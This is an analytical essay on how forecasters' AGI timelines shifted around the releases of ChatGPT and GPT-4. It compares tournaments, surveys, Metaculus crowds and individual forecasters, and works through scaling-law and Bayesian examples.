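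### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants wrote down their reasoning, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. They could earn prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. Forecasting closed on 31 October, so ChatGPT could not have influenced the results.

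In one question, superforecasters and experts predicted when a single system would first be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews and learn a particular video game quickly. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered. Only nine of the experts worked on AI, and their median was also 2046.

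Hadshar judged this target harder than the weaker Metaculus question and easier than the stricter one. The Metaculus medians that day were 2028 for the weaker question and 2040 for the stricter one. The superforecasters thus expected this target to be reached twenty years later than the Metaculus crowd expected a harder one to be, although both groups had seen the same AI models. That gap is larger than the crowd's whole revision after ChatGPT.

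After the tournament, the organisers ran a survey between November 2022 and February 2023. It comes close to a before-and-after test of ChatGPT's effect because some answers came in after the release. The 78 superforecasters surveyed gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, which looks like a move towards later dates. But for this question the organisers defined AGI by its economic effect, as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor fully or to cause a change on that scale. The answers were also inconsistent. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years.

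The tournament and the survey shared one question about rapid growth, which was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey, an odds ratio of 1.1. If ChatGPT changed their view of AI's effect on the economy, the change was small, though many of them may have answered the survey before trying ChatGPT.

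### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong records on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. In late 2022 it gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042 and 73% by 2100. On 21 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release and before GPT-4's, eight members met to revise the forecast because Epoch AI wanted current figures for its review. On average, they gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with a median of 2041.

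The target was a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who had better general knowledge than 95% of the population and could consult experts. To pass, the system had to convince at least half the judges that it was more human than at least a third of the human participants. The team asked its members to follow the spirit of this definition, because judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become enormously useful.

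Samotsvety's new forecast implies about a 51% chance of AGI by late 2042, which raises the odds by that date from 0.47 to 1.04, a factor of about 2.2. The odds by 2100 rose by a factor of 1.6. The 2022 figures don't include a median but imply one in the 2060s, so the median moved more than twenty years earlier, and the time remaining until it fell by more than half. Samotsvety described the old probabilities as only a bit lower than the new ones.

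Six of the eight members had medians between 2034 and 2039, while the other two chose 2050 and 2060, which pulled the average up to 2041. Epoch AI averaged the forecasts differently, by fitting a curve to each member's answers and combining the curves. It got a 60% chance by 2050 and an 89% chance by 2100, with a median of 2043. Using those figures would lower the odds ratio for 2042 to about 2.0 and raise the one for 2100 to about 3, so the ratio for 2100 is not very reliable.

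The group gave three reasons for the change. Its members had spent more time thinking, including about whether they were mostly hearing arguments from people who expected AGI soon. They had used current AI systems a lot, had seen others build new applications on them and knew that Microsoft was negotiating to invest billions more in OpenAI. They had also given less weight to generic priors, which are estimates based on how long people have been trying to build AGI rather than on the details of current AI.

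The simplest generic prior is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures and no successes. If each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, counts as one failed attempt, the chance of AGI in 2023 is 1/68, or 1.5%, and the chance within twenty years is about 23%. Davidson developed a more careful version called semi-informative priors. He thought Laplace's rule gave the first attempt far too high a chance of success, and he allowed for growth in computation and in the number of researchers. According to Epoch AI's summary, his version gives a 6% chance of AGI by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

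Most of the team had moved away from generic priors and towards picturing AI progress year by year and estimating what might interrupt it, such as a war over Taiwan. Epoch AI thought this shift was a large factor in the team's revision. Reweighting can produce a large revision without any new information. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the generic prior of 11% by 2050 and to a direct estimate of 70%, for a combined forecast of about 41%. If the forecaster then gives the generic prior only a fifth of the weight, the forecast rises to 58% and the odds double. These weights and the 70% are invented, but the resulting revision is about as large as the team's.

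The factor of 2.2 is therefore an upper limit on how much ChatGPT and the other news of those months changed the group's forecast, unless further thinking also gave the group reasons to expect AGI later. The group's track record is little evidence of whether it revised by the right amount, because that record comes mostly from questions about politics and technology that resolve within a year.

### The AI Impacts surveys

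AI Impacts surveyed researchers from 12 June to 3 August 2022, before ChatGPT, and again from 5 to 24 October 2023, after GPT-4. The first survey had 738 respondents and the second had 2,778. Most questions went to only some respondents, and in 2023, 1,714 people forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Grace and colleagues report that the year with a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, after barely moving between 2016 and 2022. The year with a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027.

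The median for full automation of labour (FAOL), the question about occupations, moved from 2164 to 2116 in the 2023 survey, in which 774 people answered it. Part of this change reversed an earlier shift to later dates, since the 2016 median was 2136. From 2016 to 2023, the FAOL median moved 20 years earlier and the HLMI median moved 14 years earlier.

The median dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved closer by almost the same share of the remaining time, 34% for FAOL and 36% for HLMI, although the first moved by 48 years and the second by 13. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the odds of each by its new median date rose by a factor of about 1.7.

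The same assumption explains most of why HLMI's median moved thirteen years while its 10% date moved only two. If the yearly chance rises from just under 2% to about 3%, the median moves from 2060 to 2047, but the 10% date moves only from 2028 to 2027. Because a single change in the yearly chance moves later dates further, the larger shift in the median doesn't necessarily mean that researchers changed their minds more about the distant future than about the near future.

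The shift is probably not due to chance differences between the samples. Grace and colleagues tested the respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities and found a significant change for both HLMI (p = .0001) and FAOL (p = .0052). But on 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average.

### Changes in who is forecasting

A crowd's median can move without anyone changing their mind if people who expect AGI sooner join or people who expect it later leave. Readers of Leong's 2022 post raised this possibility immediately, because the weaker Metaculus question had grown from 284 to 354 forecasters in a month.

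If all 70 newcomers named very early dates and the original 284 members kept theirs, the median of the enlarged crowd, with equal weights, would be the 177th earliest date. Seventy of the earlier dates would belong to newcomers, so the median would be the 107th earliest date among the original members. About 38% of the original members had already given that date or an earlier one. How many years the median moves depends on how widely the original members disagreed.

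Newcomers on Metaculus have more influence than this, because the community forecast gives recent submissions extra weight. One user estimated that about √*n* new forecasts can substantially move the median of *n* forecasters, which is about 17 for a question with 298 forecasters. About 60 people joined the weaker question within a few days of the April fall, so newcomers alone could have caused much of it.

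By spring 2023 the same question had 747 forecasters. Even if everyone from April 2022 was still taking part, they made up less than half of the crowd, so newcomers could have determined the median. The stricter question had 314 forecasters on 11 October 2022 and 315 in November, just before ChatGPT, but these counts don't include anyone who joined afterwards.

A change of membership can still be informative, because people may join after reading new research and drawing a sensible conclusion from it. One of Leong's readers argued that in a real-money market it would not matter whether old or new participants had moved the price. On Metaculus, where no money is at stake, he thought the change might merely reflect who had joined. Another reader could not tell whether the newcomers had thought carefully about the April papers or had panicked and followed the crowd.

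Comparing forecasts by the same people at different times avoids the problem of changing membership. Samotsvety's two forecasts came from much the same members, and their odds roughly doubled. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* plots individuals who have published more than one forecast, and most of them moved their forecasts earlier during 2023 and 2024. People who publish repeatedly are not a random sample, and some may publish because they have changed their minds. Still, new membership cannot fully explain the general move toward earlier dates.

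AI Impacts did not follow the same people either. In 2022 it surveyed researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new and old venues held similar opinions, so the wider sample probably explains little of the 13-year change.

Bias from who chose to respond is harder to check. Only 17% of the researchers contacted in 2022 responded, and Epoch AI warned that those who expected AGI soon might have been keener to take part. That would make a given year's median too early, but it would distort the revision only if the tendency grew or shrank between surveys. This is possible, since ChatGPT made the subject much more prominent. In 2023 most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but nobody could compare respondents' timelines with those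 of nonrespondents.

In the Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median chance of a year of more than 15% growth before 2100 was 25%, based on five responses. In the survey afterwards it was 5%, based on 23. With so few respondents, a change in who answered is a likelier explanation for the drop than a dramatic loss of confidence in AI during the months when ChatGPT appeared.

### The revisions compared

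*When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives 2036 as Cotra's median for transformative AI (TAI) in a 2023 discussion. In August 2022 she had put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 35%. The rise to 50% increased her odds by a factor of 1.9 over a period that included ChatGPT's release.

The table measures remaining time from the date of the later forecast, so passing time does not count as revision. The odds ratios for Metaculus and AI Impacts depend on interpolation or on assuming a constant yearly chance. Under that assumption, the odds ratio at the new median follows from the share of remaining time removed, so the last two columns are not always separate evidence. Davidson's row shows the effect of adding feedback from AI research to Cotra's model, not a revision by one forecaster.

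In the periods that include ChatGPT's release, the medians moved by between two and 48 years, but the odds ratios all lie between about 1.7 and 2.2. Cotra and both Metaculus crowds revised their odds more in the period before ChatGPT than in the one after. The forecasters read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. Hadshar found tournament teams citing Cotra's report and other forecasts' recent shifts to earlier dates as reasons to expect AI sooner.

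| Forecast and target | Period | Forecasters | Median, before and after | Years earlier | Share of remaining time removed | Odds ratio, and its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, TAI | 2020 to August 2022 | 1 | 2050, 2040 | 10 | 36% | 3.0 (2036) |
| Cotra, TAI | August 2022 to 2023 | 1 | 2040, 2036 | 4 | about 25% | 1.9 (2036) |
| Cotra's model with Davidson's feedback, TAI | 2020 to 2023 | – | 2053, 2043 | 10 | 33% | about 2 (2043) |
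| Metaculus, stricter AGI | March to October 2022 | 314 in October | 2057, 2040 | 17 | 49% | 2.4 (2031) |
| Metaculus, stricter AGI | October 2022 to spring 2023 | 315 in November | 2040, 2031 | 9 | 50% | 2.0 (2031) |
| Metaculus, weaker AGI | March to October 2022 | 284 in March | 2042, 2028 | 14 | about 70% | about 3.5 (January 2026) |
| Metaculus, weaker AGI | October 2022 to spring 2023 | 747 in spring | 2028, 2026 | 2 to 3 | about 50% | about 2 (January 2026) |
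| Samotsvety, AGI | late 2022 to January 2023 | 8 | 2060s, 2041 | over 20 | over 50% | 2.2 (2042) |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | summer 2022 to October 2023 | 1,714 in 2023 | 2060, 2047 | 13 | 36% | 1.7 (2047) |
| AI Impacts, FAOL | summer 2022 to October 2023 | 774 in 2023 | 2164, 2116 | 48 | 34% | 1.7 (2116) |

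## How far ChatGPT and GPT-4 exceeded what had been forecast

Most of the forecasters roughly doubled their odds of AGI over periods that include ChatGPT's release. Whether that was the right amount depends largely on what they already expected of language models. Several groups had written down their expectations before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

### Capability, trend, investment and attention

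ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought four kinds of news at once, and only some of it bears directly on arrival dates.

A new capability, such as passing a bar exam, removes one obstacle on the way to AGI, but it should change a forecast only if the forecaster had expected that obstacle to last longer.

The question about trend is whether AI was improving faster than before. Suppose AGI is 20 years away at the old pace. If one model arrives a year ahead of schedule and progress then returns to the old pace, AGI comes a year sooner. If the pace has permanently risen by a quarter, AGI is 16 years away. A single release is not enough to tell which has happened.

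Investment affects later models. In a forecast based on compute, such as Cotra's, a tenfold larger budget brings the predicted date forward by up to about four years.

Public attention to a model has no direct bearing on when AGI arrives, since the model is equally capable whether a thousand people have tried it or a hundred million. Attention can still affect the date indirectly, by attracting money and researchers or by provoking regulation. A forecaster who has already accounted for those effects should not shorten the timeline again because the public was amazed.

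### What scaling laws predicted

A language model trains by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how wrong those predictions are on average. The scaling laws for loss that researchers measured before GPT-4 are smooth curves that fall as developers train with more computation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this one:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computation used in training, and c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. If b were −0.05, for example, ten times as much computation would cut that term by 11%, and 10,000 times as much would cut it by 37%.

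OpenAI fitted this curve to small models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the curve to predict the model's final loss on internal OpenAI code excluded from the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

The company also predicted something closer to a skill, the rate at which GPT-4 would solve the short Python programming problems in a set called HumanEval. It did so from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. For a selection of problems, it found that

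−(average of log pass rate) ≈ αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. A smooth curve of this kind can look like a sudden leap. Each time the left-hand side halves, a typical pass rate might go from 1% to 10%, then to 32% and then to 56%. Someone who looked only at pass rates would see a model that could hardly program become one that usually succeeded, although the underlying quantity had fallen steadily throughout.

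OpenAI recorded its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty, and the predictions held up well except in the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. The method extrapolates from the pass rates of smaller models, which is unreliable for problems those models almost never solve. Forecasts of AGI mostly concern abilities that no existing model has, so this limitation matters more for them than it did for OpenAI.

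In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie and colleagues used a public contest to collect 11 datasets on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, even though the larger models had lower overall loss. One of the tasks, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of by how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at it with scale, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. In 2024, researchers were still looking for tests on which scores follow predictably from scale (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*).

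OpenAI published no advance predictions for the exam results that drew most of the attention. GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored at about the 10th. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% and GPT-3.5 got 70.0%. But the two models got the same marks in the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination and in two Advanced Placement English exams.

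One outsider used published scaling laws to forecast a loss of 1.87 for GPT-4, and later reviewed the forecast in *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions*. OpenAI did not publish a comparable figure, so the retrospective infers a loss of about 1.85 from GPT-4's MMLU score. This is not an independent measurement of the loss, but it does mean that the MMLU score was only slightly better than the forecast loss implied.

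### Who learned the most from GPT-4

Someone who already trusted scaling laws had less to learn from GPT-4 than someone who didn't. For example, two hypothetical forecasters might both think there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2040 if scaling keeps working and a 10% chance if it doesn't. They also agree that a model as good as GPT-4 is three times as likely if scaling keeps working as if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether scaling will keep working, which one thinks is 90% likely and the other 30%.

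| | Trusts scaling | Doubts scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that scaling keeps working, before and after GPT-4 | 90%, 96% | 30%, 56% |
| Chance of AGI by 2040, before and after GPT-4 | 37%, 39% | 19%, 27% |
| Odds ratio for AGI by 2040 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Even the doubter's revision is smaller than the doubling most groups made. To double the odds on this evidence alone, a forecaster would need to start with stronger doubts about scaling or think more depends on it.

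People who trusted scaling laws could still be surprised by later developments. In *Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from around the time of GPT-3, Gwern argued that models would keep gaining abilities with scale and complained that the idea was very unpopular. He also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to make many organisations change their research philosophies, let alone start an arms race. A reader who agreed with him on both points would not have been surprised by GPT-4's abilities, but would have been surprised by the rush of competitors after ChatGPT.

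### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

The best record of what people expected of language models before ChatGPT comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. One was MMLU. Another was MATH, a set of problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, on which computer science undergraduates had scored between 40% and 90%. The other two tested video recognition and the ability to classify images altered to fool the model.

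| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (altered images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. In a 2023 post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best score in 2021 had been about 7%, and "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark, had said that accuracy was rising so slowly with model size that substantial progress would require better algorithms.

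The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google published the record score, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. Until then the record had been about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. The contest also paid an average of only about $20 per participant for each question, and its website limited how wide a forecast could be. Neither limitation applied to Samotsvety, a group Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast. Yet Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of what Samotsvety expected for 2026.

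*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the contest as evidence that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. There is less evidence about experts than this suggests. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that the MATH forecasts were more aggressive than his own, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. But Cotra looked for advance predictions by other machine learning researchers and found none.

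In July 2022, after seeing the first year's results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score by then was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was GPT-4's 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated the MMLU score for the second year in a row.

GPT-4's MMLU score was therefore very surprising by the expectations of 2021 but not very surprising by the best forecasts of July 2022. Two questions are limited evidence, but the timing fits the Metaculus medians, which fell the most before ChatGPT's release. Forecasters who had already revised their timelines after the results of spring and summer 2022 had much less reason to revise them again when GPT-4 showed the same kind of progress in March 2023.

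### The Persuasion Tournament's benchmark questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked about benchmarks. By the time it closed, participants could see that forecasters had been wrong about MATH, and one cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate future progress.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four questions about AI. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

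| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still thought each one less likely than not. Because all four results depended on the same improvement in language models, they were not separate surprises. A forecaster who expected slower improvement would have given all four too low a probability.

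The same people expected too much of climate technology, so a general reluctance to believe in new technology doesn't explain their errors on AI. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

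It is harder to draw conclusions about AGI dates from these scores. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views of long-term risk, including the risk from AI. Weighting participants by their record on the 38 questions would therefore not have clearly changed the group's long-term view. The errors do show that many forecasters underestimated how fast language models would improve, and revisions after 2022 may have partly corrected this.

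MMLU and MATH are now of little use for comparing leading models, which score near the top of both. GPT-4 was already close to 89.8% on MMLU, the designers' estimate of expert performance.

### Forecasts of spending

The tournament's forecasters seem to have been even further off on the cost of training. Planned Obsolescence reports that both the experts and the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. The experts had started with a much higher figure and lowered it after discussion with the superforecasters. In 2023, Cotra expected the most expensive run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

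The disagreement comes from growth rates. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's figures with those Epoch AI used in its own forecasting model. Epoch assumed that spending on the largest runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' range was 6% to 11% and the experts' was 6% to 20%. Spending would double about every four years at the experts' fastest rate and in less than two and a half years at Epoch's slowest.

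The investment that followed ChatGPT was a stronger reason to expect AGI sooner than anything the chatbot could do, at least for forecasters who held the tournament's view of spending, because it increased the computation they should have expected developers to have in every later year. Epoch's assumptions already included rapid growth, so forecasters who used them should have revised much less on the same news.

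### Survey milestones met within months

AI Impacts also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the answers from the 2016 and 2022 surveys against what had happened by 2023. Nine milestones from the 2022 survey had been reached, all before the respondents' median date.

| Milestone | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | Year reached |
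|---|---|---|---|
| Win at the level of the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group previously unseen objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than those in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
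| Answer easily searched but open-ended questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write an essay for a high-school history class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

The judges credited ChatGPT with reaching the five milestones dated 2022. Respondents had placed these five, four, five, ten and nine years away, but ChatGPT came out less than four months after the survey closed. Eight of the nine milestones fell outside the respondents' 90% intervals.

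The respondents' dates were unreliable, which weakens what at first looks like the clearest sign that ChatGPT was far ahead of expectations. They expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, although an AI called Pluribus had reached it in 2019. They also gave future dates for two milestones that AI had reached in 2021. Someone who expected in 2022 that AI would need three more years to write a quicksort program had not followed the news, so their surprise at ChatGPT reflects inattention as well as progress. Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the milestones that respondents expected soonest and those that AI reached first.

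He thinks many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable and would have given much the same number whenever they were asked. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later. Such guesses happened to work well in 2016, when six milestones arrived earlier than predicted and six arrived later. By 2022 some moderately difficult tasks were only months away, so guessing the same way produced dates that were too late.

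The count of nine early and none late also partly reflects when Alexander checked. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could yet be late in 2023. Alexander calls his grading subjective, and whether ChatGPT answers factual questions "better than an expert" depends a good deal on which expert it is compared with.

### Barnett's revision and a reader's reply

In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett explained on LessWrong why he now expected transformative AI sooner. That April, he had offered to bet against people with short timelines. His December post, *Updating my AI timelines*, gave a median of 2047 and a most likely year of around 2035 for an event comparable to world output growing by more than 30% in a year.

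His first reason was that long chains of inference, in which one mistake can ruin the result, seemed less of an obstacle for language models than he had expected. After using several models, including ChatGPT, he decided that such chains were about as hard as other problems on which the models were already making progress. He explained in a comment that he had earlier tried to get GPT-3 to hold a conversation and had found its replies incoherent. Using ChatGPT convinced him that he had just been bad at writing prompts. He called this a stronger reason to revise than almost anything else he had seen from a language model.

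Barnett didn't think that GPT-3.5, the family of models to which ChatGPT belonged, had major new capabilities. He attributed the change in his view to "my own prior state of ignorance". That can still be a sound reason to revise a forecast. Correcting an underestimate of what existing models can do shortens the estimated distance to AGI, even if progress has not sped up. Someone who already knew how to prompt GPT-3 well had no such error to correct.

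His other reasons had less to do with the chatbot. He had built a forecasting model that gave a median of 2037, and he trusted it more than his intuition. He had thought more about AI speeding up AI research, and he had concluded that companies might soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. He also gave some weight to the fact that almost everyone else was moving to earlier dates, even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. Finally, he now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20. This last change, which came from reconsidering politics, could alone account for a decade or more of his revision.

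One reader replied that essentially the same observations had not shortened his timeline. His median was already between 2032 and 2042. He had expected AGI to need one further piece, a way for models to generate their own training data, and ChatGPT did not change his estimate of when that would come. It did make him more worried about how dangerous AGI might be, because it suggested that a tuned model with a longer memory might be enough to reach AGI without a better-understood method.

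Barnett and the reader may have agreed about the evidence. ChatGPT's coherence was improbable under Barnett's earlier view, while the reader already thought AGI could arrive as early as the year Barnett came to consider most likely.

### What was weak evidence

Most people noticed ChatGPT's release, but it gave little information about the trend, because OpenAI had tuned an existing kind of model for conversation. Readers of Barnett's post pointed out that an earlier model, text-davinci-002, which some of them had already used, belonged to the same GPT-3.5 series. One of them had tested text-davinci-002 on puzzles about cause and effect, such as whether a window would still have broken if only one of two people had thrown a rock at it. It gave nonsense about half the time, while ChatGPT answered well. Another reader later tried two such puzzles on three models from the series, and all three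 got the same one right and the other wrong. These are too few puzzles to show how much the tuning added.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 provide better evidence on this point. On multiple-choice exam questions, the version tuned with human feedback did no better on average than the untuned one. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam skills came mostly from its initial training on text. If the same was true of GPT-3.5, the tuning that produced ChatGPT mainly made existing abilities easier to use. Greater ease of use mattered a great deal commercially, and therefore for investment, but people who had followed the earlier models had already seen most of those abilities.

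Good conversation was also weak evidence about long tasks. A chatbot replies in seconds, but an AI that replaced a researcher or an office worker would have to pursue a goal for weeks and recover from mistakes along the way. A sceptical reader of Barnett's post predicted that AI would remain limited to short, self-contained jobs, and complained that no GPT model could yet order him a USB stick online. Another reader, who had seen the same chatbot, expected AI to be able to do this by 2024. In Cotra's terms, success at predicting the next word supports the idea that short-horizon training produces useful models, but is less informative about whether AGI will need training on tasks that last hours or days.

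GPT-4's programming scores in March 2023 supported the same conclusion. It solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones from the practice site Leetcode. Its rating in Codeforces programming contests was below the 5th percentile of human competitors, as was GPT-3.5's.

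## The case that the revisions were about the right size

ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than most people had forecast in 2021, but by mid-2022 the best forecasters already expected scores close to GPT-4's. On this view, the two models were moderately surprising and justified a moderate revision, and most forecasters made one when they roughly doubled their odds of AGI by a given date. Their medians moved by a decade or more only because the forecasters had spread their probability over many decades.

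Forecasters mostly make this case about their own revisions. In the comments on *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett told a reader that ChatGPT's underlying abilities were "solidly on the right end of the distribution of what I had previously believed". He had thought such a model possible but hadn't expected it. Samotsvety described its members' experience with current systems, and the news of Microsoft's investment, as "another round of information". Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a 2023 essay about the danger from AI rather than its arrival date, but his reasoning applies to both. He thought it could make sense for people to become more worried after GPT-4 if they had not expected AI to improve so soon. He wrote that, given his own explicit beliefs, he should not have been very surprised.

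Carlsmith also notes that, by conservation of expected evidence, a coherent person should never see more than a 1/*x* chance of a probability later growing *x*-fold. The stricter Metaculus forecast implied about a 33% chance of AGI by October 2031 before ChatGPT and 50% after GPT-4. A coherent forecaster could have thought a 1.5-fold rise like this up to 67% likely. Samotsvety's probability of AGI by late 2042 rose from 32% to 51%, for which the limit is 63%. A coherent forecaster therefore need not have considered either revision improbable beforehand. This only weakly supports the view that the revisions were about the right size, because much smaller rises would also satisfy the rule.

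The timing of the revisions is also consistent with good forecasting. A new model is never certain to appear in a given month, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should tend to move to earlier dates around releases and to later ones in quiet periods. GPT-4 came out roughly when people who followed the field expected it, so the main news was its quality.

### A worked example with two hypotheses

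An invented example shows how far moderate evidence can move a median. Under hypothesis A, developers can reach AGI by scaling up present methods, and the median wait from 2022 is 13 years. Under hypothesis B, AGI requires new ideas, and the median wait is 50 years. Within each hypothesis, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived yet, stays constant over time. A forecaster in 2022 gives A a 30% probability and B a 70% probability.

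The chance that AGI has still not arrived after *t* years is

0.3 × 2^(−*t*/13) + 0.7 × 2^(−*t*/50)

The median is the year when this sum falls to 0.5. It does so after 32.4 years, when the first term is 0.05 and the second is 0.45, so the median is about 2054.

Suppose that language models as good as ChatGPT and GPT-4 were three times as probable under A as under B. The odds on A then rise from 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, to 1.29, which gives A a weight of 0.56 and B a weight of 0.44. With these weights, the sum falls to 0.5 after about 21.8 years, when the terms are 0.18 and 0.32, so the median is now about 2044. The table repeats the calculation for other likelihood ratios.

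| Likelihood ratio for A | Weight on A | Median wait in years | Median date | Odds ratio for AGI by the new median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 30% | 32.4 | 2054 | – |
| 1.5 | 39% | 28.1 | 2050 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 56% | 21.8 | 2044 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 81% | 15.9 | 2038 | 2.2 |
| Proof of A | 100% | 13.0 | 2035 | 2.8 |

A likelihood ratio of only about 2.8 is enough to move a forecaster's median by ten years. Evidence that strong is common. An event provides it if it has a 70% chance of happening under one hypothesis and a 25% chance under the other. A ten-year drop in the median therefore doesn't show that the forecaster panicked.

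In this example, even proof that scaling suffices would bring the median forward by only about 19 years, to 2035. If a forecast that started from the same estimates moved forward by more than that, the forecasters must have changed their dates under A or B, or different people must have been forecasting.

The last column matters when comparing the example with the published odds ratios, because a likelihood ratio of 3 for A is weaker evidence for AGI by 2044 than for A. AGI has a 69% chance of arriving by 2044 under A and a 26% chance under B, so learning which hypothesis is true would still not settle the date. A ratio of 3 for A raises the combined chance from 39% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 1.6. To double the odds of AGI by the new median date, the ratio for A would have to be about 6, which it would be if the models were 90% likely under A and 15% likely under B. Forecasters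 who doubled their odds therefore treated the evidence as moderate if it bore directly on the date, but as fairly strong if it told them about the date only by showing whether scaling works.

### How the starting weight changes the answer

The same evidence has a different effect on people who start with different weights on A.

| Likelihood ratio for A | Median, starting from 10% on A | Median, starting from 30% on A | Median, starting from 60% on A |
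|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 2066 | 2054 | 2043 |
| 1.5 | 2063 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 3 | 2057 | 2044 | 2038 |
| 10 | 2045 | 2038 | 2036 |
| Proof of A | 2035 | 2035 | 2035 |

A forecaster who starts at 10% needs a ratio of about 3.4 for a ten-year revision, only slightly more than a forecaster who starts at 30% needs. For a forecaster who starts at 60%, no evidence about scaling could produce a ten-year revision, because the median can fall by only about eight years.

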